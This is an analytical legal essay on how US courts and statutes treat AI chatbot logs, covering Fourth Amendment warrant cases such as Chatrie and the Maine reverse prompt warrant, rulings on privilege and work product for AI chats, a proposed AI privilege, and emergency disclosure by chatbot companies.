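The US Supreme Court returned to the question on 29 June 2026 in *Chatrie v. United States*. The case began in May 2019, when an armed man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. He seemed to be talking on a phone as he approached, but police had no suspect. They obtained a geofence warrant, which requires a company to find the devices that were in a particular area at a particular time. The warrant covered Google's Location History, an optional feature that recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres.

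The search had three steps:

1. Google gave police location data, without names, for every user within 150 metres of the credit union during the hour around the robbery. There were 19.
2. Police picked nine of them, and Google supplied two hours of their movements, including outside the circle.
3. Police picked three, and Google identified them. One was Okello Chatrie.

To find those 19 people, Google scanned the location data of 592 million, according to *Hey You, Get Out of My Cloud Data!*, an article in the California Law Review.

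The Court held, six to three, that police had conducted a search. The government argued that two hours of data revealed too little to count as one. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that even a short trip to a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic is private, and that the Fourth Amendment has never applied only to large intrusions.

The government also argued that the third-party doctrine applied because Chatrie had chosen to turn the feature on. Kagan pointed out that Google had repeatedly urged people to turn it on and had warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without it. More broadly, she reasoned that almost everything on a smartphone, including sending an email, requires the user to opt in to some service. In her view, people do not share private information with a company, in the sense that matters for the doctrine, "just by doing the ordinary things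 cell-phone users do".

In the passage most important for chatbots, Kagan compared Google users' location records to "emails, documents, photographs, or calendars", which a user reasonably regards as his own even though they are stored on Google's servers. Users consulted and edited their location records like a personal journal.

Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but would have scrapped the *Katz* test. He thought the data was still Chatrie's property even though Google held it, because Chatrie could edit, export and delete it, and Google had promised to protect it from unauthorised access.

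Justice Samuel Alito wrote the main dissent. He compared Google to the bank in *Miller* because Google used the location data for its own business, including targeted advertising, and told users that it might share the data with police. Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined that part of his opinion. Justice Clarence Thomas joined only Alito's argument that the Court should not have taken the case, partly because Google has since changed how it stores location data.

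The majority did not decide whether the warrant was valid and sent that question back to the appeals court. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have held that at least the last two steps were unconstitutional, because officers chose whom to investigate further without a judge's approval. The officers at first wanted more data on all 19 people and narrowed the list only because Google insisted.

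Chatrie himself may not benefit from the ruling, because under the good-faith exception courts usually admit evidence if officers reasonably relied on a warrant that later proves invalid. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) predicts that the exception will defeat his claim. The first defendants to challenge a new kind of chatbot warrant could likewise win the constitutional argument and still have their chats admitted as evidence.

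### Does the Fourth Amendment protect chat logs?

The argument that it does has three premises:

1. People reasonably regard their chats as private and as their own.
2. They do not lose that privacy by typing the chats into a company's service.
3. When police obtain material of this kind from the company, they conduct a search, even if they take only a little.

If all three are true, police generally need a warrant, except in situations such as an emergency.

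*Chatrie* strongly supports the third premise, since the majority refused to exempt small amounts of data. The first also looks sound. EFF compares a chat to a handwritten diary and argues that asking a chatbot a question deserves the same protection as drafting an email. The lawyers on a privacy conference panel described by Perkins Coie thought chats might reveal even more than location records, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, beliefs and relationships. Users can also reread and delete their chats, which matters under Gorsuch's property theory.

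Still, *Chatrie* is about location. Alito wrote that Google search histories fall "squarely within the third-party doctrine", and Suarez and Mieczkowski note that federal courts have often rejected privacy claims over them. A short prompt can look just like a search. But most chat histories also contain drafts, uploaded files and long explanations, which are more like the documents on Kagan's list.

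The second premise is the most open to dispute. In *Warshak*, the email company carried messages between people, but a chatbot company receives the messages itself and its software writes the replies. A prosecutor could therefore argue that OpenAI resembles the bank in *Miller*, which was a party to its customer's transactions. The prosecutor could also point out that nobody has to use ChatGPT.

*Chatrie* weakens the comparison with the bank. Google also processed the location data it received, turning it into maps, traffic updates and recommendations, and Location History was optional. Kagan's list includes calendars and private documents, which may have no recipient except the company that stores them. If a letter drafted in Google Docs is private, it is hard to see why the same letter drafted with ChatGPT should not be.

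A court that follows the majority's reasoning should therefore conclude that obtaining chats is a search. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* is more cautious about cloud data in general, predicting that protection will depend on how far users treat the material as their own and how much it reveals about them.

The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (May 2026) found that federal courts did not appear to have decided whether users have a reasonable expectation of privacy in chatbot histories. The question remains open because police have had little reason to test it. OpenAI already requires a warrant for the text of chats, so investigators usually get one first.

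### Links, plug-ins and training

A tenant who asks ChatGPT how to answer her landlord has the strongest privacy claim if she keeps the chat to herself, because the only outsider that receives it is the company running the service.

Suppose she posts a link to the chat on a public forum. A police officer probably does not need a warrant to read it, because she chose to publish the chat. If she sends the link only to her sister, the public has not seen the chat, but her sister can show it to the police. She has not published her other conversations in either case, so police who want those from OpenAI should still have to treat them as private.

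The question is harder if she connects a legal-advice service to ChatGPT through a plug-in and the service receives part of her conversation. The conference panel warned that a court might find no reasonable expectation of privacy when a chat passes through third-party plug-ins or several layers of AI agents, because so many companies can see the data. The number of companies is a poor test, since an ordinary email may also pass through several. It makes more sense to consider each company's records separately. If the legal service charges her for an appointment, its record of the sale resembles a bank record, but that does not make her original conversation with ChatGPT any less private.

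She may also have agreed to let OpenAI train future models on her chats. In *Chatrie*, the majority acknowledged that Google used location records to improve its apps, but still found a search. Gorsuch wrote that the data remained Chatrie's even though Google had a right to use it for certain purposes. Only Alito, joined by Barrett, treated the company's own use as a reason to deny protection. Consent to training therefore seems to weaken a user's claim less under the Fourth Amendment than under the SCA, where courts may ask whether a company holds data "solely" to serve the customer.

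Safety monitoring could be a bigger problem. The *Warshak* court left open the possibility that customers lose their expectation of privacy if a provider's terms say that it will audit, inspect and monitor their emails. AI companies scan chats for dangerous uses, and a prosecutor could argue that users know this. A defendant could reply that accepting a company's safety checks does not mean agreeing to let police read everything.

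### The Sherlock Holmes warrant

The first known federal warrant to OpenAI came from a case in which investigators knew what a suspect had typed but not who he was. Homeland Security Investigations had been trying since 2019 to identify a person who helped run at least 15 child-abuse forums on the dark web, Heise reported. The suspect mentioned to an undercover agent, in a chat on one of the sites, that he used ChatGPT.

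He then told the agent about two exchanges. In one, he had asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q, a character from *Star Trek*, and he shared the answer with the agent. In the other, he had asked for a very long poem, and he pasted in a sample that ChatGPT had written about the song "Y.M.C.A." in the style of Donald Trump. Neither exchange had anything to do with the crimes, but agents could use them to find his account.

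Prosecutors obtained the warrant in September 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service, the warrant specified the user by the Sherlock Holmes prompt, which the warrant dated to about 18 April 2025, and by ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI had to hand over identifying details from April, including names, login credentials, IP addresses and session records. *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data In First Known Warrant* (Brewster, 2025) made the case public in Forbes on 20 October, after a court in Maine unsealed the warrant. Brewster reports that agents also wanted payment data and details of the user's other conversations.

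Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts* reported that the department had not asked for identifying information, because it believed it already knew who the man was. The Congressional Research Service's description of the warrant contradicts this.

OpenAI returned an Excel spreadsheet, but its contents are not public. Abdalla writes that the demand helped to solve the case. But Heise reports that investigators did not depend on the data, because the suspect had revealed identifying details in other conversations with the agent, including that he had lived in Germany for seven years and that his father had served in Afghanistan. These and other clues led agents to a 36-year-old who had worked at a US air base in Germany.

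Even people who worry about such warrants thought this one was suitably narrow. Jennifer Lynch, a lawyer at EFF, noted that it focused on two prompts from one user. Pfefferkorn explains in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* that agents already had ample evidence linking one person to the abuse sites. They asked only for the account that had entered one specific prompt and received two specific, lengthy answers, so they were very unlikely to get the wrong person.

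The answers probably narrowed the search more than the prompt did. Other fans might well ask about Sherlock Holmes and Q, but a chatbot's wording is normally partly random, so two people who type the same question will almost never get the same long reply.

The warrant narrowly limited whose data agents could get, but was perhaps less strict about which data. If Brewster's account is right, agents sought conversations that the suspect had never mentioned. Proof that an account belongs to a suspect does not show that every chat in it is evidence. The limit to April 2025 would have reduced that problem if it also covered the conversations.

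### A warrant for a known account

In January 2026 the FBI obtained a warrant for a man's conversations with Grok, xAI's chatbot. He was accused of harassing and threatening the husband of a woman he knew. Agents received prompts that had generated about 200 pornographic videos of a woman who closely resembled the wife, according to an affidavit described in Court Watch's *FBI Got Grok to Hand Over Prompts Used to Create Nonconsensual Porn*. The FBI also alleged that he had used Grok to write a complaint to the husband's employer.

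The FBI wanted the contents of a known user's account, while agents in Maine already knew some of an account's contents and wanted to identify its user. The Grok prompts were also evidence of the alleged harassment, whereas the Sherlock Holmes prompt only identified a user. A judge can treat a warrant like the FBI's much like one for a suspect's email. The Maine approach raises a further problem because other people may have typed the same words.

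### The dispute over reverse prompt warrants

Pfefferkorn calls a warrant like the one in Maine a reverse prompt warrant. It starts from a prompt or answer and requires the company to identify the account it belongs to. It is similar to the geofence warrant and to the keyword warrant, which requires a search engine to identify who looked up a certain term. Police investigating an arson, for example, might ask Google for a list of everyone who searched for the building's address. Pfefferkorn points out that the list could include the arsonist, but also party guests, a taxi driver and someone delivering pizza.

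Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, objects to reverse searches in general. According to Pfefferkorn, he argues that the SCA probably does not authorise them, that they likely violate the Fourth Amendment, and that police will probably extend them to chatbots. Pfefferkorn objects mainly to overbroad reverse searches. In a brief supporting Chatrie, Graham (2026) warned the Supreme Court that if it approved the warrant in his case, many other sources of data could lead to invasive reverse searches.

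Police have a serious argument for these warrants, because some crimes leave no suspect and a company's database may hold the only lead. In *Chatrie*, the government defended the warrant by arguing that officers had probable cause to believe Google had information that would help solve the crime. On this view, it does not matter that most of Google's users are innocent. In *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978), the Supreme Court let police search a student newspaper's office for photographs of an assault, although they suspected nobody at the paper.

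Critics reply that a database is not a single place like an office. In *Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a warrant to search a bar did not entitle police to search a customer who happened to be there. The outcome may depend on whether judges think of OpenAI's servers as one company's office or as hundreds of millions of separate accounts. *Chatrie* strengthens the critics' case because it treats what people store on a company's servers as their own.

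The Fifth Circuit, an appeals court covering Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, accepted a version of this argument in 2024, holding that geofence warrants are general warrants, the open-ended kind that British officers used against the American colonists (The Regulatory Review, *The Fourth Amendment Gap in the National AI Framework*, 2026). The Fourth Circuit, which heard Chatrie's case before the Supreme Court did, split seven to seven on whether there had been a search.

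A strict ban could rule out even the Maine warrant, which was aimed at one man, because OpenAI presumably had to search many people's chats to find his. But a computer search that looks for an exact passage and returns only the matching account reveals almost nothing to police about everyone else. The number of innocent people a warrant exposes seems a better test than the number of records a machine scans.

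Free speech is another reason for caution. In *People v. Seymour* (2023), the Colorado Supreme Court held that judges must examine warrants for search histories with "scrupulous exactitude", because searching the internet is a form of expression. The court based the right to privacy on Colorado's constitution, so other states need not follow that part of the ruling. But the concern about expression also applies to chatbots. Pfefferkorn asks whether OpenAI would fight a warrant for people whose prompts concerned a protest, an abortion or their immigration status.

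### A strange prompt and a common one

The number of innocent people caught depends mostly on how common the prompt is. Take a chatbot with 800 million weekly users, about as many as ChatGPT had in late 2025, and two prompts that police might search for:

- "Write a sea shanty about my uncle Osric's three-legged ferret and its feud with the parish council."
- "How long does rat poison take to work?"

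The expected number of innocent matches is the number of accounts searched times the chance that an innocent user typed the prompt in the relevant period. Suppose that chance is one in a trillion for the shanty prompt and one in 100,000 per week for the rat poison prompt. The last column assumes the culprit typed the prompt.

| Search | Accounts searched | Innocent accounts expected | Share of matches belonging to the culprit |
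|---|---|---|---|
| Shanty, worldwide, one week | 800 million | 0.0008 | More than 99.9% |
| Rat poison, worldwide, one week | 800 million | 8,000 | 0.01% |
| Rat poison, one city, one week | 1 million | 10 | 9% |
| Rat poison, one city, one day | 1 million | 1.4 | 41% |

Most of the 8,000 people would have an innocent reason for their prompt, such as a rat problem, a sick dog or a detective novel they were writing. Limits on place and time help a great deal, but even the one-day search of a single city would probably expose someone innocent.

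The table also favors the police because it assumes that the poisoner asked a chatbot, and he may not have. If the chance that he did is only one in five, the share for one city over one week falls from 9% to about 2%. In the Maine case, agents already knew about the prompt because the suspect had told them what he typed.

A search for the original sentence could also miss the poisoner, who might have asked "when will the rats die?" instead. Police could ask the company to identify everyone who discussed the subject, but that would include many more people and require the company to judge what each conversation meant.

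A judge could first require the company to report only the number of matching accounts. If one account matched, police could then ask for its owner's name. If 8,000 matched, the judge could refuse to let the search go further, and the company would not have disclosed anyone's identity or conversations. Requiring a judge's approval at each later stage would also answer Jackson's objection to the warrant in *Chatrie*.

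### Since the Maine warrant

As of early December 2026, only one reverse demand to an AI company appears to be public, and no court appears to have ruled on whether such demands are constitutional. In May, the Congressional Research Service found no binding federal decision on the subject. Abdalla was still using the Maine case as the example in November.

The later demands that are publicly known involve people whom police had already identified. In *United States v. Kim*, a federal judge in Manhattan refused in June to quash a warrant for a securities-fraud defendant's ChatGPT records, according to Suarez and Mieczkowski. The defendant objected that the search would include privileged material about his defence, but the judge allowed him to claim privilege over particular items later.

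The public record is probably incomplete, since courts can keep warrants under seal. Damien Diggs, a former US Attorney in Texas, predicted "a lot more warrants" like the Maine one, according to Winston & Strawn's *Damien Diggs Discusses Use of Generative AI Chats as Digital Evidence* (2025). Geofence warrants spread quickly once police learned that Google would comply. Google received its first in 2016. It received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

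OpenAI might have grounds to refuse a broad demand, because its policy requires requests to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue" and the rat-poison question would not do that. But in the Maine case, OpenAI sent agents a spreadsheet even though they could not give the company a name or an email address. Pfefferkorn infers that a company able to find one account from a prompt could also list every account where that prompt had been entered.

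## Confidentiality, privilege and users' chats as evidence against them

A warrant requirement limits how police obtain a chat, but it does not keep the chat out of court once they have it or apply when a former employer requests it in a lawsuit. A person usually needs a privilege to keep a relevant chat out of evidence. US law has no privilege for conversations with a chatbot, so users have tried to claim older protections for people preparing a legal case.

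### Private, confidential and privileged

Something is private if other people should not look at it without a good reason. It is confidential if the person who receives it has a duty not to pass it on. It is privileged if a court cannot force anyone to reveal it, even if it would be useful evidence.

A diary is private but not privileged. A bank owes its customers confidentiality but hands over their records when a court orders it to. What a client tells a lawyer to get legal advice is private, confidential and privileged.

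Chat logs are closer to the bank records. The tenant who asks ChatGPT about her landlord can reasonably expect her chat to stay private, and OpenAI's policies restrict who it can share the chat with. But if the landlord sues her and asks for everything she wrote about the lease, she cannot refuse just because the chat is personal. A protective order could limit who reads it, but she would still have to hand it over.

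Two legal protections might help her. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer to obtain or give legal advice. The work product doctrine covers material that someone prepares because of a lawsuit, such as notes on what to argue. The doctrine comes from *Hickman v. Taylor* (1947), and Rule 26(b)(3) now includes it for federal civil cases.

Work-product protection is weaker than attorney-client privilege in one respect, because an opponent can sometimes overcome it by showing a substantial need for the material. But it is harder to lose, because disclosure to an outsider generally forfeits the privilege but forfeits work-product protection only if the outsider is an adversary or the material is likely to reach one. A chatbot company is an outsider, but it is rarely an adversary unless the user is suing it.

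### A defendant's chats with Claude

Bradley Heppner, a former chairman of the financial company GWG Holdings, learned in 2025 that he was the target of a federal fraud investigation. Although his lawyers hadn't suggested it, he used Claude to write reports on what he might argue in his defence. His prompts included things the lawyers had told him, and he later shared the reports with them. FBI agents searched his home that November and seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges with Claude. Prosecutors agreed not to read the documents until a judge had ruled on his claim of privilege.

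At a hearing on 10 February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff said he was "not seeing remotely any basis" for attorney-client privilege, according to Nixon Peabody's *AI-generated documents may not be privileged* (2026). He explained the ruling a week later in *United States v. Heppner* (2026), describing the question as new nationwide. He found that the documents lacked at least two, and perhaps all three, of the elements of privilege.

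Claude is not a lawyer, and Rakoff wrote that this "alone disposes" of the claim. He added, quoting the law professor Ira Robbins's *Against an AI Privilege* (2025), that privileges depend on "a trusting human relationship", such as one with a licensed professional who owes duties to the client and can face discipline.

Rakoff also found that the chats were not confidential. Under Anthropic's privacy policy, the company collected prompts and outputs, used them for training, and reserved the right to disclose data to third parties, including regulators. It could disclose data in connection with a dispute even without a subpoena. Rakoff cited Judge Stein's ruling on the 20 million ChatGPT conversations, which had found that users lack a substantial privacy interest in chats they "voluntarily disclosed" to OpenAI. Stein's finding concerned a de-identified sample, but Rakoff applied it to one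 named man's notes on his own defence.

The opinion is least convincing where it relies on the privacy policy. Email companies also reserve rights over what they store, yet clients don't lose privilege by emailing their lawyers. Rakoff did not need this argument for most of the documents, because the fact that Claude is not a lawyer was enough to deny privilege.

Heppner had also shared information from his lawyers with Claude, and that information may have been privileged. Rakoff held that Heppner gave up any such privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic, as he would have by telling any other third party. On that view, a client who pastes a lawyer's email into a chatbot to ask what it means may lose the privilege in the email. More than a dozen large US law firms have since written advice for clients, and one added a warning to its client contract, according to ABA Journal's *Lawyers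 should alert clients that AI prompts can be used in court*.

Rakoff considered the third element, the purpose of getting legal advice, a closer question. Heppner's lawyers maintained that he had used Claude in order to talk to them. Rakoff answered that the test was whether Heppner wanted legal advice from Claude, which disclaims giving any. He relied on Claude's reply when prosecutors asked whether it could give legal advice, but that reply is slim evidence of what Heppner had intended months earlier.

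The court left open the possibility of a different result if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude. Claude "might arguably" then have counted as their agent, like the accountants and other specialists whom lawyers sometimes hire to help advise a client.

Rakoff also rejected the work product claim, because Heppner's lawyers had neither prepared the reports nor asked for them, and the reports did not reflect the lawyers' strategy at the time. He saw the doctrine as protecting how lawyers think. Under a federal rule, a defendant does not have to give prosecutors documents he made for his own defence before trial, but Rakoff held that the rule did not apply because agents had seized the reports under a warrant.

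Heppner's trial ended in May with convictions for securities fraud and wire fraud, among other charges.

### A self-represented plaintiff's use of ChatGPT

On the day Rakoff ruled from the bench, Anthony Patti, a magistrate judge in Michigan, reached the opposite result on work product in *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026). Sohyon Warner, who by then had no lawyer, was suing her former employer, Gilbarco, for racial discrimination. The company demanded all documents and information about her use of AI tools in the lawsuit, and Patti rejected the demand.

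Rule 26(b)(3) protects material prepared in anticipation of litigation "by or for another party or its representative", so its wording covers someone working without a lawyer. Gilbarco argued that Warner had lost this protection by using ChatGPT. Patti disagreed, writing that chatbots "are tools, not persons", even if they have administrators in the background. He agreed with Warner that Gilbarco's theory would remove protection from almost everything people now draft with software.

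The ruling is weaker as a precedent than the quotations suggest. Patti denied the request mainly because Gilbarco had filed it after the deadline. Work product was only an alternative ground, and he added that the material was irrelevant or, at best, not worth the burden. In the same order he also refused to give Warner the company's internal investigation reports, and wrote that each side wanted the other's thought processes while shielding its own.

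### How later courts have ruled

In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.* (2026), Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell gave the fullest answer to the idea that using a chatbot gives up all privacy. Archie Morgan, who was representing himself in a lawsuit alleging workplace discrimination, did not want to tell V2X which AI tool he used. The judge noted that nearly all electronic communication passes through some company's systems and, drawing on Fourth Amendment cases, reasoned that this "does not forfeit all privacy". She thought the case for privacy might be stronger for chatbots than for email because many chatbots are designed to draw people out. She held that work-product protection can cover AI use, but ordered Morgan to name any tool he had given V2X's confidential files, because the name would not reveal his strategy.

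*Are AI Legal Chats by Non-Lawyer Officers and Directors Discoverable?* (Weinstein, Richter and Epstein, 2026) describes a Texas decision from June, *Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital*. The plaintiff company's head, who was not a lawyer, had uploaded case documents to ChatGPT throughout the litigation, and the other side found out during the trial. The court protected the uploaded material under a Texas rule worded more broadly than the doctrine Rakoff applied, but it still made the company identify every document from the other side that had been uploaded.

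The latest ruling in the law firm Crowell's case tracker (2026) is *Fontainebleau Florida Hotel v. Boteach*, from October. A federal judge in Florida refused the defendant's request to protect all its chats with AI models as a class, but allowed it to claim protection for particular documents if it could show that it had prepared them for litigation, even without a lawyer's direction.

| Ruling (2026) | Who used the chatbot | Did the court protect the chats? | Limit |
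|---|---|---|---|
| *Heppner*, New York, February | Criminal defendant with lawyers | No | The result might differ if lawyers had directed the use |
| *Warner*, Michigan, February | Plaintiff without a lawyer | Yes | The request also came too late |
| *Morgan*, Colorado, March | Plaintiff without a lawyer | Yes, in principle | He had to name the tool |
| *Tate*, Texas, June | Non-lawyer head of a company | Yes | The company had to list the uploaded documents |
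| *Fontainebleau*, Florida, October | Defendant in a civil suit | Not automatically | It must justify each claim |

The New York state ruling in June that protected John Recchio's ChatGPT records fits the same pattern. As of early December 2026, no appeals court appears to have decided the question, so judges can still disagree.

### What separates the cases

Dominguez Braswell distinguished *Heppner* because it was a criminal case, which Rule 26(b)(3) did not govern, and because Heppner had lawyers but acted apart from them, whereas a self-represented person is both party and advocate. Both differences are real, but the courts disagree more than they suggest. Rakoff expressly disagreed with *Shih v. Petal Card* (2021), a civil case in which another New York judge protected material prepared without a lawyer's direction. He would probably have doubts about *Tate* and *Fontainebleau* as well.

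The civil rule favours the other judges because it refers to a party, not only the party's lawyer. McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI’s Evidentiary Issues* (2026) calls Rakoff's work product ruling surprising. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends the decision, treating the chatbot as something a person talks to. Heppner's law firm, Quinn Emanuel, takes the opposite view in *A Tool-Based Framework* (2026).

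Weinstein and colleagues see the question of whether Claude is a tool as the main divide between the courts, but attorney-client privilege fails on either view unless a lawyer is involved. If Claude is a tool, using it does not disclose anything to a person, which helps the user argue against waiver. But it does not turn the user's notes into a conversation with a lawyer, any more than a word processor would.

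Work-product protection is also narrow. It may cover the tenant's chat about how to answer her landlord's lawsuit, but it does not cover what she asked about the lease a year earlier, before anyone expected a dispute, or anything she typed about her health or marriage.

### When an opponent's secrets go into the chat

Lawsuits also bring other people's confidential files into chat logs. The clause that Dominguez Braswell added to the protective order in *Morgan* bars both sides from entering such files into an AI tool unless the provider's contract forbids training on them, restricts sharing them, and lets the user delete them. She acknowledged that this rules out most free and cheap chatbots, and that people without lawyers will be affected most.

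AI agents make these clauses harder to apply, because a user can let a program read a folder without uploading anything by hand. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) reports a 2 December ruling in *Airbnb v. Tillman*. Alan Tillman, defending himself in a trademark case, had given OpenAI's Codex agent access to Airbnb's confidential files. He argued that he had never uploaded them because they stayed on his own drive, but he conceded that the program had reviewed an expert report. The judge held that he had violated the protective order by giving Codex access without first certifying the safeguards the order required.

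### Routes that bypass the company

Heppner's chats came from his home, and the other disputes concerned what one party to a lawsuit had to hand over to the other. None began with a demand to OpenAI or Anthropic, so company policies protect users less than they appear to. OpenAI may insist on a warrant before handing over chats, but an officer holding an unlocked phone can read them without OpenAI's help.

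Waldvogel and De Vynck (2026) surveyed public records and local news for the Washington Post article *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*. They found chatbot logs cited in 12 court cases over the past two years. The true number is certainly higher, because police and litigants do not have to present everything they collect, and many local cases never make the news.

In Springfield, Missouri, police suspected a student, Ryan Schaefer, of damaging 17 cars in a campus parking lot, and he agreed to let them search his phone. At about 3:47 a.m. on the night of the damage, he had asked ChatGPT how much trouble he was in and whether "they" could know it was him. He pleaded guilty and received five years of probation in July. Michael Price of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers said chats often reach criminal cases this way, because most people consent when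 officers ask to see their phone. They have the right to refuse unless police have a warrant.

In another case, a boy whom court papers call R.K.C. sued Meta, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, alleging that their apps had addicted him and harmed his mental health. In October 2024, when he was 14, he had asked ChatGPT what his father meant by a remark about a million-dollar settlement. The companies' lawyers put that question and other intimate chats into the public record. His lawyer said the logs did not affect how the case ended.

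The third example shows the kind of evidence courts would lose if chats were off limits. A Michigan tyre salesman let his former employer, which was suing him, search his devices. The company found that he had asked ChatGPT whether Yahoo could still retrieve an email he had deleted, even under a subpoena. In August a judge called his conduct "compelling evidence" of intentionally withholding information and awarded the employer legal fees.

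People also share their chats voluntarily, and anyone who receives a shared link can save the page and pass it to a lawyer or the police. In a Delaware case against Krafton, the company's chief executive had asked ChatGPT how to avoid a large payment to the key employees of a business Krafton had bought. ChatGPT suggested firing them for cause or taking over the business, and supplied talking points and letters. The judge compared this advice with what Krafton then did, and found that the stated reasons for the firings were a pretext. Nobody raised privilege, which Weinstein et al. attribute to the executive having shown the chats to colleagues.

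Deleting such a chat can make matters worse, because a person who reasonably expects a lawsuit has the same duty to preserve evidence that OpenAI had in the copyright case. Weinstein and colleagues advise companies to include prompts and outputs when they instruct staff to preserve evidence, and to consider telling staff to turn off temporary chats.

### Altman's proposal for an AI privilege

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants the law to protect chats much as it protects conversations with professionals. Business Insider reported that he had raised the idea earlier, in an interview about a health-coaching venture he was promoting with Arianna Huffington. In June 2025, after the order to preserve deleted chats, he posted that talking to an AI "should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor" (quoted in White, *The “AI Privilege” Delusion*, 2025). The next month he told a podcast that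 if someone confides in ChatGPT and a lawsuit follows, "we could be required to produce that" (quoted in Kumar, *Not covered under legal privilege*, 2025).

He argues that people confide in chatbots as they do in a doctor, that society benefits when they can speak freely, and that the law should therefore extend to chatbots the protection it gives doctors and lawyers.

R.K.C.'s chats are good evidence that people confide in chatbots. In a post quoted in Quartz's *Sam Altman knows people don't want to chat a snitch*, Altman called ChatGPT accounts perhaps "one of the most personally sensitive accounts you'll ever have". But much of what people type is nothing like a medical consultation. By OpenAI's count, about half of messages ask for something and a little over 10% express personal reflections, according to Tech Policy Press' *When Conversations With AI Become Evidence*. Confiding is also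 not enough to create a privilege, and diaries don't have one. Doctors and lawyers can lose their licences for betraying a confidence, while chatbots are unlicensed and their makers owe users only what their terms and general law require.

The strongest argument for a privilege is that it encourages candour. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the Supreme Court recognised a privilege for psychotherapy, partly because patients would otherwise keep quiet. That privilege deprives courts of little evidence, since much of what it protects would not exist without it. But hundreds of millions of people already write freely to chatbots without a privilege, so creating one would deprive courts of evidence that does exist, such as the chats of the Michigan salesman and the Krafton executive.

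Many users seem to speak freely because they do not know that their chats can end up in court. As more of them find out, some will stop asking about a suicidal thought or a symptom. The case for a privilege depends most on how many would stop, which *Jaffee* does not settle for chatbots. Robbins weighs candour and personal autonomy as reasons for a privilege but rejects it as premature, at least under present conditions.

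Even a privilege modelled on a therapist's would have gaps. People who sue over harm to their mental health often have to disclose their treatment records, so R.K.C. might have lost the protection anyway. In *Warner*, for example, Patti's order shielded the plaintiff's use of ChatGPT but made her sign releases for the records of two therapists and a doctor.

OpenAI would also benefit from a privilege, which would spare it demands like the one for 20 million conversations and make its product more attractive for sensitive questions. Yet in August 2026 it asked a judge to dismiss a privacy suit because the user had accepted terms allowing it to disclose prompts to third parties, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). OpenAI can want a better law while defending itself under the present one, but its defence denies the confidentiality that every privilege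 Altman cites requires.

Chats are also a record of how ChatGPT behaves. The News International reported that OpenAI has already tried to keep the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats confidential in lawsuits over its own conduct. If a company could invoke the privilege, it could withhold the best evidence against its product, whereas a doctor cannot use a patient's privilege to escape that patient's malpractice suit.

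A narrower law could avoid much of this by giving the privilege to the user alone, making an exception for suits about what the chatbot wrote, and covering only health or legal services that accept a professional's duties, including a ban on training on the chats. Congress or a state legislature could pass such a law. Federal judges can also recognise new privileges, as they did in *Jaffee*. But Laura Abelson, a law professor at Southern Methodist University, told the Washington Post that they are very unlikely to do so for chatbots without legislation.

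## Emergency disclosure and reporting users to the police

Police obtained Ryan Schaefer's chat because he let them search his phone. A chatbot company can also give a user's chat to the police without a warrant, and sometimes without being asked.

When police have a warrant, the company must comply or challenge it in court. In an emergency, such as a kidnapping, police can ask for data without going to a judge, but the company may refuse. A company that notices a threat in a chat may also report it without being asked. US law treats these reports much like emergency requests, but has a separate rule for child sexual abuse material.

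| How a chat reaches the police | Who starts it | Main US law | May the company decline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warrant | Police | Section 2703 of the Stored Communications Act (SCA), if it covers chatbots | Only by challenging it in court |
| Emergency request | Police | Emergency exception in Section 2702 | Yes |
| Report of a violent threat | Company | Emergency exception in Section 2702 | Yes |
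| Report of child sexual abuse material | Company | 18 U.S.C. 2258A | No |

### The emergency exception and the child abuse rule

Section 2702(b)(8) lets a provider give the content of communications to a governmental entity if the provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. The exception applies even if that belief turns out to be wrong. When Congress wrote the exception in 2001, it required "immediate" danger, but Congress dropped that word a year later.

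The exception allows disclosure to a governmental entity, which the SCA defines as a US federal, state or local agency. Read literally, it does not let a US company send the text of a chat directly to Canadian police. The company could alert the FBI, which could pass on the warning. If the SCA does not cover chatbots, this restriction does not apply.

An officer who makes an emergency request to OpenAI must describe the emergency, explain why there is no time to get legal process, and say how the data would help avert the danger. The company decides case by case and may delay telling the user. OpenAI's checks matter because no judge reviews the request. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that hackers posing as police had used forged emergency requests to get customer data from Apple and Meta.

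Companies have no such choice about child sexual abuse material. Under Section 2258A, a provider that learns of an apparent offence must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a nonprofit that passes reports to the police. Large providers face fines of up to $850,000 for a first knowing and wilful failure to report. The law does not require providers to search for the material. It covers electronic communication and remote computing services, the SCA's two categories, so whether it covers chatbots is also open to argument. OpenAI reports anyway, and its *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 such reports for the first half of 2026, compared with 28 emergency requests from governments.

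No federal law imposes a similar general duty to report a user who seems to be planning violence.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, an automated system at OpenAI flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. Fortune (2026) reported that her conversations described gun violence. Human reviewers considered whether she had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to alert the police.

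Some employees thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged OpenAI to contact Canadian police, according to CIPPIC, a technology law clinic in Ottawa. The company's policy required signs of "credible and imminent planning", and it decided the messages didn't meet that standard. It banned the account without telling the police. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, a Canadian research group, notes that OpenAI also gave "over-enforcement" as a reason, since police arriving unannounced at a young person's home could do harm.

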